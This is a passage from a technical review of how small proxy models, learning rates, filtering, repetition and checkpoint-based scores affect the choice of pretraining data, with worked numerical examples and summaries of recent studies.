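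Small runs also add noise. Suppose one recipe is truly better by 1 point at the small scale, and each run's result has a standard deviation of 1 point. If each recipe is run once, the better one scores higher 76% of the time. Averaging three seeds per recipe raises this to 89%, and a true difference of 2 points raises it to 92% even with one seed. Magnusson and colleagues found that both the noise and the size of the difference matter in practice. Small models predicted the winner well on MMLU because results varied little between seeds, and on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, because the recipes' results were far apart.

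However, *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* reports that no proxy size has a decision accuracy above 0.89, which is too low to rule out the error described earlier, in which the worst recipe comes first. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.977 between the 530-million-parameter models and the targets when results are pooled over all recipes and benchmarks. A proxy with that correlation could still rank the worst recipe first on every benchmark, because much of the correlation can come from some benchmarks being easier than others. These are worst cases, and real proxies are unlikely to fail so badly, but training the top few recipes at a larger size protects a developer better than relying on the proxy's top recipe alone.

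### Extrapolating from several sizes

A ranking from a single size must be wrong whenever one recipe overtakes another between that size and the target. Scaling laws could in principle predict such crossings. For each recipe, Magnusson and colleagues trained models of several sizes and fitted two curves:

L(C) = A/C^α + E

Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The first equation predicts loss L from compute C, and the second converts that loss into accuracy. The remaining symbols are constants fitted separately for each recipe. The recipe with the highest predicted accuracy at the target's compute is the winner.

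The researchers tried eight versions of this method, and none chose better than a single-size ranking using the same compute. Part of the reason may be that extrapolation magnifies noise, because a small error in α barely changes the fit at small sizes but changes the predictions more as size increases. The method also splits its compute across runs at several sizes, while a single-size ranking can use all of it at the largest of those sizes.

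The recipes' curves often cross in the data, but real crossings are hard to distinguish from noise. Rankings from a single model size already order four in five pairs of recipes correctly, so Magnusson and colleagues infer that relatively few real crossings occur between the small models and the target. This inference only covers sizes up to 1 billion parameters.

### Benchmarks that are too hard for small models

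Results varied widely across the ten benchmarks in the average. On ARC Easy, small models could predict the winning dataset with 100,000 times less compute than a target run. HellaSwag required much more compute, and its decision accuracy stayed flat until the small models passed a certain amount. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only unfinished runs of the target models did better than guessing.

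One remedy is to score small models by the probability they assign to the correct answer instead of by accuracy, since this probability can rise before a model gets any more questions right. On MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding benchmarks, small models scored this way correctly predicted over 80% of the time which recipe would give the target model higher accuracy, using 0.01% of the target's compute. Small models' accuracy had been almost useless for choosing between recipes on the coding benchmarks.

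Adding up the probabilities of all the listed answers, right and wrong, worked about as well, even though this total doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total reflects how much the model has been exposed to the subject, since even the wrong answers to a biology question use biological vocabulary. Small runs may therefore rank recipes partly by how much relevant text they contain, since a model can pick up a subject's vocabulary long before it can answer the questions.

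On several benchmarks, the probability measures did not become better predictors as the small models grew, and sometimes became worse. Accuracy predicted better once the small models used more than about a tenth of the target's compute. On two mathematics benchmarks, neither accuracy nor the probability measures predicted which recipe would give the more accurate target. Predictions on both were over 80% correct when the researchers judged the targets, as well as the small models, by the probability of the correct answer, but a developer who does this is selecting for that probability instead of accuracy.

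### Testing small models on worked solutions

In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) looked for a better measure for reasoning tasks, where accuracy can be misleading. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy tended to fall as it trained on more data, while larger models improved steadily on the same data.

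Their method, rBridge, has a much stronger model write out a solution to each problem and measures how well the small model predicts that text. Each token's loss is multiplied by a weight:

weighted loss = −log P(token) × w(token)

P is the small model's probability for the token. The weight w is based on the stronger model's confidence in the token, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The idea is that the stronger model will be more confident in tokens that the problem determines, such as the result of a sum, than in layout or phrasing. If the small model gives a probability of 0.1 to both the result of a sum and a line break, each has a loss of 2.3. With a weight of 0.9 for the result and 0.2 for the line break, the weighted losses are 2.07 and 0.46.

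On the *DataDecide* recipes, rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% with proxy models of fewer than 100 million parameters. It matched the decision accuracy of the other measures with 100 to 733 times less compute. The test used only ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA because harder benchmarks such as MATH500 were too noisy at that scale, so it does not show that such small models can choose data for mathematics.

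For harder benchmarks, Koh and colleagues compared a 1-billion-parameter proxy with models of 13 and 32 billion parameters. They fitted curves to predict each larger model's accuracy on six benchmarks from the proxy's results. The table shows the average fit (R², where 1 is perfect) and, for the 13-billion-parameter model, the average error in points on held-out data.

| Proxy measure | R², 13B | Error, 13B | R², 32B |
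|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.304 | 3.7 | 0.312 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answers | 0.485 | 5.2 | 0.488 |
| Loss on the stronger model's solutions | 0.867 | 1.5 | 0.820 |
| The same with weights (rBridge) | 0.874 | 1.4 | 0.826 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from using full solutions, and the weights add little. The benchmark's answers are often short or oddly formatted, while full solutions look more like the text the small model was trained on.

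However, every point in these fits comes from the same data at a different stage of training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens, so the fits do not compare datasets. Both models generally improve during training, so a measure that improves smoothly will fit well even if it can't be used to distinguish a good dataset from a bad one.

In a smaller test, Koh and colleagues compared two datasets. They applied the curves fitted on the first dataset to a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the second, and predicted the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model. The predictions ranked the two datasets correctly on all five benchmarks, including MATH500, the only one where the second dataset won. But the target models scored 2.8% and 3.6% on MATH500, a difference of four problems, and the predicted accuracy on CommonsenseQA was almost ten points too high. The result is encouraging, but one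 pair of datasets is too few to show that the predictions are reliable.

### Choosing among eighty measures

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also test small models on expert solutions, but try many more ways of scoring them. They combine ten token-level measures, such as loss or whether the expert's token is among the model's top guesses, with eight sets of weights. A model's score on a solution is the weighted average

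score = Σₜ wₜmₜ / Σₜ wₜ

where mₜ is the measure at token t and wₜ its weight. The method needs only the text of the solutions, so people or models that do not reveal their probabilities can supply them.

The best combination for the *DataDecide* recipes was the share of tokens for which the expert's choice was among the model's five most likely, with more weight on common tokens. It reached a decision accuracy above 0.85 with about 0.001% of the target's compute, roughly the amount used to train a 4-million-parameter model. Ranking by benchmark accuracy took about 10,000 times more compute to do as well. The new measure also beat rBridge at almost every level of compute.

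The comparison favours the new measure because Patel and colleagues chose it from 80 candidates after seeing how well each one ranked these recipes, so some of its lead may be luck. Their ranking of 18 finished models on six reasoning benchmarks gives an idea of how much this can matter. The best single measure, chosen using all the results, had an average Spearman correlation of 0.62 with the models' accuracy. When they chose the measure using only some of the benchmarks and models, and tested it on the remaining benchmarks, the correlation was 0.54. The measure chosen most often this way gave more weight to rare tokens, the opposite of the best measure for choosing recipes, so developers can't assume that a measure that works for one decision will work for another.

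As in the small-scale rBridge test, the target models had about 1 billion parameters and the benchmarks were fairly simple. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown their measures can select pretraining data for reasoning tasks.

### A small change in learning rate

*DataDecide* used the same training settings for all models of the same size, whatever the data recipe, but different data may need different settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues show that a modest change in the learning rate can change which of two datasets performs better.

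The researchers trained GPT2-Small, a language model with 125 million parameters, on DCLM and on a version with stricter limits on repetition. For example, the stricter version drops a document if repeated five-word sequences make up more than 8% of its characters, while the original allows 15%. With the lower of two ordinary learning rates, the original DCLM gave a lower loss on the Pile and higher average accuracy on five benchmarks. With the slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both measures. Each run was repeated with three seeds.

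Larger models have the same problem. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on six mixtures of RedPajama web text, which is grouped by how closely each document resembles Wikipedia. At a learning rate of 0.003, the mixture with 70% of its text from the more Wikipedia-like groups appeared best. But when they tuned the learning rate separately for each mixture, the 70% mixture's loss was more than 0.05 higher than the 50% mixture's. Training runs with learning rates below 0.001 gave the correct ranking.

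### A reversal in one training step

A single step of gradient descent shows how this can happen. If the learning rate is η, the change in the loss on the validation data (here, the reference set) is approximately

Δ ≈ −η ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ + (η²/2) ∇ℓᵀ H ∇ℓ

where ∇ℓ is the gradient on the training data, ∇ℓ_val the gradient on the validation data, and H the Hessian of the validation loss. The first term is gradient similarity, now for a whole dataset. The second is the cost of curvature, which grows with the square of the learning rate. At a very low rate only the first term matters, but at a higher rate the second can outweigh a difference in the first.

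Suppose that two datasets produce these changes:

A: −η + 200η²

B: −0.9η + 50η²

A's gradient is slightly better aligned with the validation data, but its curvature cost is four times as high.

| Learning rate | Change with A | Change with B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.000282 | −0.000266 | A |
| 0.001 | −0.00080 | −0.00085 | B |
| Best for each (0.0025 for A, 0.009 for B) | −0.00125 | −0.00405 | B |

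The order reverses at a rate of about 0.00067. A developer would choose A when comparing the datasets at 0.0003 and B when comparing them at 0.001, even though the data and model are the same.

B also wins by a wide margin when each dataset has its own best learning rate. Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend comparing datasets at a very low rate to find the one that does best after tuning, but here that would choose A, the wrong dataset. If a is a dataset's gradient similarity and c its curvature term ∇ℓᵀH∇ℓ, the best possible improvement in one step is a²/(2c). At a very low rate, the ranking depends only on a. The two rankings agree if curvature varies little between datasets or if better-aligned datasets also tend to have lower curvature, but the expansion guarantees neither. It explains why the learning rate can reverse a ranking, but the case for very low rates has to rest on the experiments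 and a separate theorem.

### Comparing recipes at very low learning rates

Wang, Wu and colleagues built 23 recipes. Ten were variants of the Pile, six were RedPajama mixtures, four were versions of DCLM with different repetition limits, and the others were C4, RefinedWeb and the original DCLM. The target models were GPT2-Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-1B. For each recipe, they tuned the target's learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small) using a grid of 72 combinations. The whole project took more than 20,000 training runs.

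When three small proxy models of 70 to 125 million parameters were trained at their standard learning rates, their rankings of data recipes by loss on the Pile had Spearman correlations below 0.75 with GPT2-Large's ranking. At learning rates below 0.0001, all three correlations exceeded 0.92. Lower rates also raised the correlation between GPT2-Small and the tuned Pythia-1B to above 0.95. If a developer tried only the top few recipes from a standard-rate ranking, the best of them could have a loss more than 0.25 higher than that of the true best recipe. Very low rates nearly eliminated this difference.

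They recommend learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual, or about 0.00001 to 0.000001 for language models. At much lower rates, numerical rounding starts to erase the updates. Within the recommended range, rankings varied less between seeds and depended little on batch size or weight decay.

They also became reliable early. With Pythia-70M as the proxy, rankings after 3,000 of 11,000 steps already correlated above 0.95 with those of the tuned GPT2-Large models. At standard rates, agreement generally improved as training continued. Checkpoints from step 1,000 were worse at every learning rate, apparently because the rate was still rising from zero. When the researchers shortened this warm-up from 2,000 steps to 200, the step-1,000 checkpoint did about as well as later ones.

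Gradient measurements support the explanation. The researchers summed the inner products of training and validation gradients over the first 2,000 steps, which amounts to a TracIn score for a whole recipe. At low learning rates, the sums from GPT2-Small and GPT2-Large had a correlation above 0.98. At higher rates, the small model's sums still had a correlation of about 0.88 with the tuned targets' results, while the correlation for its actual loss fell below 0.4. Gradient similarity therefore predicts the tuned result for these recipes, unlike in the example with A and B.

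The choice of recipes and validation data may have made this easier. A model trained at a very low learning rate learns little, so its loss mainly reflects how closely the training text resembles the validation text. The main validation set and ten of the 23 recipes came from the Pile. Correlations also improved on nearly all individual subject areas and benchmarks, which suggests that the effect is not limited to the Pile's overall mix. A useful further test would be how well very low rates distinguish recipes that resemble the validation data equally but differ in some other way, such as factual accuracy.

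### What the theorem proves

The theorem concerns a network with two layers. The weights of the first layer are random and stay fixed, and training changes only the second. With m hidden units, the output for an input x is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ θᵢ σ(uᵢ · x)

where the uᵢ are the random weights, σ is a fixed function and the θᵢ are the weights to be learned. Training starts from zero and uses each example once, with squared error as the loss. The theorem makes five assumptions about each dataset:

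- Its labels are an exact function of the inputs, without noise.
- Its inputs cover the whole input space.
- The random features can distinguish functions in every direction (formally, the smallest eigenvalue of their kernel is above zero).
- An infinitely wide network could represent the labelling function.
- With a wide enough network and long enough training, the learning rate that is best for the validation loss also leads the network to fit the training labels exactly.

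The best achievable loss of a dataset is the validation loss of its labelling function. If two datasets differ in this respect, the network is wide enough and the number of steps T is large enough, then any learning rate in the range

c₀/T ≤ η ≤ min(αbm, η_max)

puts their expected validation losses in the same order as their best achievable losses. Here b is the batch size, and c₀, α and η_max are constants that depend on the datasets. The proof shows that each network's expected loss comes within a third of the gap between the two best achievable losses, so the order can't change. The error from the network's limited width shrinks as m grows, the error left over from the starting point shrinks as training continues, and the error from random batches is proportional to η/(bm).

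The theorem's lower limit on the learning rate requires ηT to be at least c₀, so it covers slow training only if the network trains long enough to fit most of what it can learn from its data. Most proxies in the experiments also train slowly but stop far short of that point. Wang, Wu and colleagues note that their recommended learning rates would be too slow for training a complete model.

The theorem's assumptions also exclude much of what developers want to compare. It assumes noiseless labels, but in natural text the same words can have many continuations. It also does not rank two datasets that have the same correct answers but different proportions of easy and hard inputs, because the best achievable loss depends only on the labelling function. Deduplication often changes those proportions. The theorem shows that low learning rates can work in principle, but most of the evidence for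 using them on language models is experimental.

### Fixed settings or tuned settings

*DataDecide* and the work of Wang, Wu and colleagues try to predict different things. In *DataDecide*, the best recipe is the one that gives the best target model under settings chosen in advance for that model size. For Wang, Wu and colleagues, it is the recipe D with the lowest value of

min over λ of ℓ_val(θ(D; λ))

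where λ stands for the training settings and θ(D; λ) for the resulting target model. In the example with A and B, suppose that the target will train at a rate of 0.0003. A is then the right choice by the first definition and B by the second, so a proxy that chooses A is either right or wrong depending on what the developer plans to do next.

Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that conclusions from *DataDecide* may be overfitted to its settings, but the two sets of results are closer than they look. If scores follow a normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.75 corresponds to ranking about 78% of pairs correctly, and 0.95 to about 90%. The proxies at standard learning rates therefore did roughly as well as the 80% in *DataDecide*, or somewhat worse. Wang, Wu and colleagues used different recipes and trained their own models, so it is still unknown whether very low learning rates would improve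 on 80% for the *DataDecide* targets.

Which definition is more useful depends on how a developer trains the final model. Nobody can train a very large model 72 times on each dataset, but developers do use smaller runs to adjust settings to the data, so most real cases probably fall between the two definitions. The results on the 25 recipes for rBridge and for Patel and colleagues' measures depend on the fixed settings used in *DataDecide*. A measure that reproduces the *DataDecide* ranking well might do worse if each recipe had its own learning rate.

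The evidence from tuned targets also stops at about 1 billion parameters and comes from models that saw each text only once. For models trained on repeated text, *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) warns that the best number of repetitions for a small model may not be the best for a larger one.

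## When does a larger training budget reverse which data is best?

The comparisons so far changed the model's size or training settings, but a developer can also train for longer. Training longer on a fixed pool of data means repeating it, and a strictly filtered pool runs out first.

### Filtering images and captions

CLIP models learn to match images with their captions. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, trained them on a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs from the web. They varied the number of pairs a model saw in training, counting repeats, from 32 million to 640 million.

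They compared training on the whole pool with training on a subset filtered by the rule used to build the public dataset LAION. The rule keeps a pair if an existing CLIP model rates the image and caption as similar enough, which left about 10% of the pool. After 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered data was 7.5 points more accurate, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond 450 million, it was less accurate than the model trained on the whole pool. By then, it had seen each of its pairs about 35 times, while the other model had seen each pair three or four times.

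The best cut-off also changed with the training budget. At 32 million pairs, keeping the top 10–20% by CLIP similarity worked best and keeping the top 40% worked worst. At 640 million pairs, the order reversed.

These crossing points may not hold for larger pools. CLIP training compares each image with the captions of other images as well as its own, so the number of possible comparisons grows with about the square of the pool size. Goyal and colleagues remark that with a larger pool, the filtered data might stay ahead for much longer than 40 passes.

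### How repeated data loses value

Their explanation starts from the usual scaling law, y = anᵇ + d, where y is the model's error, n the number of samples seen and d the error that no amount of data removes. The exponent b is negative, and better data has a more negative b. Leaving out d, the slope of this curve is

dy/dn = b · y/n

As long as b stays constant, going from n₁ to n₂ samples multiplies the error by (n₂/n₁)ᵇ. Goyal and colleagues assume that b is constant within one pass through the data and halves every τ passes:

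bₖ = b · (1/2)^((k−1)/τ)

The error after k passes is then

yₖ = a · n₁^b₁ · (n₂/n₁)^b₂ · … · (nₖ/nₖ₋₁)^bₖ + d

where nⱼ is the number of samples seen by the end of pass j.

Suppose that a filtered pool holds 10 units of data, with b = −0.30 and τ = 1. An unfiltered pool has b = −0.20 and is so large that training never repeats it. With a = 1 and d = 0, the errors are:

| Units seen | Passes over the filtered pool | Error, filtered | Error, unfiltered |
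|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.501 | 0.631 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.452 | 0.549 |
| 60 | 6 | 0.431 | 0.441 |
| 70 | 7 | 0.431 | 0.428 |

Training on the unfiltered pool becomes better than training on the filtered pool between the sixth and seventh pass over the filtered data. The second pass over the filtered pool cuts the error by 10%, but the seventh cuts it by less than 0.1%. Training on the filtered pool can't bring the error below about 0.43, however long it continues, while training on the unfiltered pool keeps reducing the error.

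When Goyal and colleagues fitted the law to real data, b ranged from −0.18 for the best tenth of the pool to −0.10 for the fourth tenth. After four passes, the best tenth was less useful than the fourth tenth. To predict results for p equally large pools combined, they averaged the exponents and multiplied each half-life τ by p, since the model returns to any one pool less often. They predicted that the top 10% would give the best ImageNet accuracy up to about 100 million samples, the top 20% up to 350 million and the top 30% after that. Runs at 32 and 640 million samples matched these predictions, although the law had been fitted only to the separate pools. All of these runs used the same batch size, and Goyal and colleagues don't know whether the fitted values would hold for a pool a hundred times larger.

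In these experiments, a larger budget changes the best cut-off but need not change the order of the examples. The similarity scores are the same at every budget, and a pair from the top tenth is still worth more than one from the fourth tenth if the model sees both for the first time. With a large budget, though, the choice is between training on a good pair for the fiftieth time and training on a mediocre one that the model has seen few times, if at all. A small or early model can therefore rank the examples correctly and still lead to a poor selection if the developer also copies the cut-off from a shorter run.

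### Repeating filtered text

With a large enough training budget, language models can do best on unfiltered data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtered the sample in five ways. The loosest filter kept half of the text, the RefinedWeb rules kept 13%, and the full DCLM-Baseline procedure kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes for longer and longer and measured the loss on three other text collections.

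The unfiltered text was the worst of the six datasets with little compute and the best with the most compute. This reversal required both a large model and a long training run. The unfiltered text eventually became the best dataset for models with 330 million parameters or more, but a 15-million-parameter model showed no sign that it would ever do better on the unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered sets. The 330-million-parameter model even improved when Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order, provided it trained for long enough. They suggest that a large model can handle bad text with separate components, whereas in a small model the bad text interferes with the good.

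The test puts strict filters at a disadvantage, because 2.1% of 670 million tokens is only 14 million, which a run of 10 billion tokens repeats about 700 times. Mohri and colleagues therefore also tried larger pools, comparing only the unfiltered text with the RefinedWeb selection. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the unfiltered text overtook the selection after about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten passes through 10 billion. Extrapolating to the 240 trillion tokens of the full collection, they place this point near 10³⁰ operations, which is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. The figure is very rough, because the extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in pool size. They expect filtering to stay important wherever compute limits training.

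*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to filtering. It compares ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over RefinedWeb text, of which DCLM-Baseline is roughly the best tenth. The filtered text did better at several compute budgets, but only with a higher weight decay. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens, one pass over fresh DCLM-Baseline text gave a score of 0.550 on a set of 22 tasks. Ten passes over a tenth as much text gave 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with twice as much. The budget at which less filtered text becomes the better choice therefore depends on the training settings, just as the learning rate can change which of two recipes performs better.

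The two results are compatible because they concern very different amounts of repetition. In the 10-billion-token pool of Mohri and colleagues, the unfiltered text became the best training data after 100 billion tokens of training, enough to repeat the RefinedWeb selection almost 80 times. Fang and colleagues stopped at ten passes, and also expect heavy repetition of DCLM-Baseline to stop being the better choice if data is much scarcer than compute.

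A moderate filter may be the best choice. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that a single pass over unfiltered text beat repeated passes over strictly filtered text, but concluded that an intermediate filter would probably beat both. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) likewise recommends using quality filters to remove bad text at scale, not to pick out a small set of the best text.

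Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, measured the training budget at which the best filter changes. They mixed high-quality text with ordinary web text and varied how strictly they filtered the high-quality part. The top 5% gave the lowest loss up to about 5 billion training tokens, when the top 10% began to give a lower loss. At 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%.

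Mixing in fresh text also made repetition less harmful. Earlier research had put the safe limit at about four passes when a model repeats its whole dataset. In the mixtures, the best number of passes over the scarce part rose to 15 or 20. Sedova and colleagues treat r passes over U unique tokens as worth

U · (1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁)))

fresh tokens, where r₁ is a fitted constant. If r₁ were 10, twenty passes would count as 9.5. The value of the scarce text levels off, but the ordinary text keeps adding to the total.

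### Mixtures that shift with scale

The best mixture of sources can change even without repetition, if a model stops learning from some sources sooner than from others. In *AutoScale*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tuned the shares of the seven sources in RedPajama for GPT-2 Large. They trained a model on equal shares, then changed one source at a time, retraining once with its amount tripled and once with it cut to a third. They fitted a curve to the resulting losses and used it to find the best shares. They did this at two budgets and tested each set of shares at both. The table gives test perplexity, where lower is better.

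| Shares | 0.3 billion tokens | 1.2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 48.04 | 28.11 |
| Tuned at 0.3 billion | 46.13 | 27.09 |
| Tuned at 1.2 billion | 46.31 | 26.97 |

Each set of shares performed best at the budget it was tuned for, but the differences were small. Using shares tuned for the wrong budget lost only about a tenth of the improvement over equal shares.

To predict the best shares for larger budgets, Kang and colleagues assume that the loss is a sum of separate terms, βᵢNᵢ^(−γᵢ), where Nᵢ is the number of tokens from source i. A source with a large γ is valuable at first but soon has little left to offer. At the best mixture, one more token from any source lowers the loss by the same amount. Suppose there are two sources and the loss is 2/N_A + 1/√N_B. The best allocations are then:

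| Total budget | From A | From B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 384 | 128 | 256 | 33% |
| 5,120 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 20% |

From each row to the next, A's allocation grows 8-fold and B's 16-fold. Kang and colleagues proved that this pattern holds for any number of sources in such a model, so the best allocations at two small budgets determine the best allocation at every larger one. In their fits, Wikipedia and scientific papers behaved like A, and C4 and Common Crawl like B.

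Kang and colleagues extrapolated data shares from runs of at most 0.6 billion tokens and used them to train GPT-2 Large on 3 billion. Its perplexity was 21.12, compared with 21.68 for the best of the established methods they tested. That comparison doesn't include a model trained on the small-run shares without extrapolation, so we can't tell from it how much the extrapolation contributed. The researchers also caution that the predicted trends don't guarantee the best mixture at each scale.

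Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, examined more directly whether scale matters, by fitting two laws to the same runs. In the first, the mixture has a term of its own:

L = E + 1/(Σᵢ Cᵢhᵢ^γᵢ) + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here hᵢ is the share of source i, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. In the first law, changing N or D does not affect the mixture term, so the best shares are the same at every scale. In the second law, A and B depend on the shares, so the best mixture can change with N and D.

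They fitted both laws to language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to predict the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion. The average error was 1.39% for the first law and 1.30% for the second. For models trained on text and images together, the second law predicted that documents interleaving text and images would become less important as the number of tokens grew, and that larger models would rely more on plain text. Yet mixtures chosen with the two laws performed about equally well in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The best mixture may change with scale, but the loss seems to vary so little around it that one mixture chosen from small runs is nearly as good. The small differences in the experiments of Kang and colleagues also suggest this.

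### Matching the number of repeats

Shukor and colleagues assume an endless supply of data from every source. If one source is scarce, a mixture chosen on a short run can be badly wrong. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed 117 million tokens of highly rated Wikipedia articles with text from a large web crawl, and looked for the mixture that gave the lowest loss on other Wikipedia articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% Wikipedia. In a run with a sixteenth of the tokens, it was Wikipedia alone.

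Training only on Wikipedia would take about two passes over the articles in the short run but 32 at the full budget, where the best mixture takes about five. Zhou and colleagues therefore cut the Wikipedia set to a sixteenth of its size, in proportion to the training budget, so that each mixture repeated the articles as often in the short run as in the full one. The share of web text selected using the short run was then within 0.10 of the best value, instead of 0.85 away.

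The correction increased the error from 0.25 to 0.55 for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. That model did best with about 24 passes at the full budget, and a sixteenth of the articles probably left it too little to learn from. Zhou and colleagues ran most settings only once. They also measured the loss only on the scarce kind of text, which favours using a lot of it in a short run, so the error might be smaller for a developer who wants a general-purpose model.

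### Easy or hard examples

Having more data sometimes changes whether to keep the easiest or the hardest examples. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) worked out the theory for a perceptron, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. A briefly trained perceptron scores each example by its distance from the boundary, and examples far away on the correct side count as easy. A new perceptron then trains only on the selected examples.

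Keeping the easy examples gives a lower error when there are few examples per parameter, but keeping the hard ones is better when there are many. Easy examples show roughly where the decision boundary lies. Once there are plenty of them, only examples close to the boundary can improve its position. Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal when they pruned CIFAR-10 by EL2N score and trained a ResNet-18. This reversal may help explain why the highest-scoring images made such poor small training sets in the experiments described earlier.

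The labels in that theory are always correct, but Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2026) allow for wrong labels in *Why Less Is More (Sometimes)*. In their model, one linear classifier labels the training data and another decides which examples to keep. The labeller is wrong on a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of the examples, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the labeller's weights and the true weights. For example, if ρ is 0.9, 14% of the labels are wrong.

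They proved that when data is very plentiful and the selector is nearly perfect, keeping the hard examples is best if the labels are nearly perfect too, and keeping the easy ones is best if they are not. This is plausible because a labeller whose boundary is slightly tilted makes most of its mistakes near the true boundary, where the hard examples are. In their simulations, discarding data helped only when data was abundant and the labeller was good; otherwise, training on everything gave the lowest error.

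The switch also occurred on ImageNet, with labels produced by a model instead of people. Keeping the easy images worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping the hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. The experiment does not separate the effect of training set size from that of labeller quality, since the larger initial training set also produced a better labeller.

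Dohmatob and colleagues apply the theory to published results on AIME, a mathematics competition. A language model fine-tuned on 1,000 selected problems solved 56.7% of the 2024 questions, while one trained on the full set of 59,000 solved 53.3%. On the hardest questions, though, accuracy was 28.4% with 1,000 examples and 64.9% with a million. They argue that the base model is a strong labeller for most questions but a weak one for the hardest. The results suggest this explanation but don't test it, because the datasets came from different projects and differ in more than size.

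### Rough scores and large datasets

Sorscher and colleagues also calculated how errors in the scoring model limit how much data can usefully be removed. If the model's boundary is 10 degrees off, it misclassifies only 5.6% of examples, but with a very large dataset, keeping less than 24% of the data brings no benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. This is because the examples it scores as hard lie near its own boundary and too far from the true one to be informative.

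The researchers saw signs of such a limit in a real network trained on photographs of house numbers. The signs appeared when they pruned the data using EL2N scores from a ResNet-18 trained for 4 epochs, but not when they used scores from one trained for 40. An early score accurate enough to discard half of a modest dataset may therefore be too rough to select a small fraction of a very large one.

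## Does using several checkpoints, or rescoring during training, solve the problem?

Scores from one checkpoint may become inaccurate as training continues. To deal with this, a developer can average scores over several checkpoints, calculate how later training changes an example's effect, or keep rescoring as the model trains. These methods need very different amounts of compute, and only some of them address the reason the scores changed.

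### Averaging over checkpoints

TracIn adds up gradient similarity over several checkpoints. Park and colleagues compared it with TRAK and found that including more epochs improved its results only a little. With 20 networks each, TracIn reached a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.056 on CIFAR-10 and TRAK reached 0.271. TracIn also took three times as long, because each extra checkpoint requires computing the gradients of the whole dataset again. A shortage of checkpoints is probably not TracIn's main weakness, because it lacks TRAK's inverse matrix, and TRAK did just as badly without that matrix in the two-class ablation described earlier.

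Extra checkpoints helped TRAK itself more. Its LDS on CIFAR-10 was 0.329 with 100 checkpoints from five training runs, close to the 0.355 with 100 separately trained networks. Averaging works well here because it reduces random noise in the scores.

An example's score can be correctly positive at one checkpoint and correctly negative at another, so a sign flip need not be noise. In the two-weight model of the dog and the sparrow, the dog's score for the sparrow at time t is 0.75(e^(−4t) − 0.25e^(−t)). Adding this up over the whole run gives 0.75(0.25 − 0.25) = 0. Training on the dog lowers the sparrow's loss early in the run and raises it by the same amount later, so the dog gets the same total score as an example that shares no features with the sparrow.

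With only a few checkpoints, the sign of the average depends on which ones the developer saved. The average is +0.16 over checkpoints at times 0, 1 and 2, but −0.04 over those at times 1 and 2 alone. Neither average measures the dog's effect on the final model, because neither accounts for what training does after each step.

### Following a change to the end of training

The formula given earlier for an example's effect on the final loss accounts for later training through a product of (I − ηH) terms. To see where that product comes from, compare two runs that are identical except that one skips example z at step t. Let δ be the difference between their parameters. Just after the skipped step, δ is η∇ℓ(z; θₜ), where η is the learning rate. At the next step both runs train on the same batch, but from slightly different parameters, so their gradients differ by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian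 of that batch's loss. The difference therefore becomes

δ − ηHδ = (I − ηH)δ

The same thing happens at every later step, so by the end of training at step T the difference is

δ_T = (I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{t+1}) · η∇ℓ(z; θₜ)

The inner product of δ_T with the final test gradient, ∇ℓ(z′; θ_T), estimates how much skipping z raises the final test loss, so a positive value means z is a helpful example.

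In the two-weight model, later training shrinks a change to the shared weight at a rate of 2 and a change to the other weight at a rate of 0.5. The table compares the dog's immediate effect on the sparrow's loss with its effect at time 2.

| Time of the extra step on the dog | Immediate effect | Effect at time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.563 | 0.018 |
| 1 | −0.055 | 0.001 |
| 2 | −0.025 | −0.025 |

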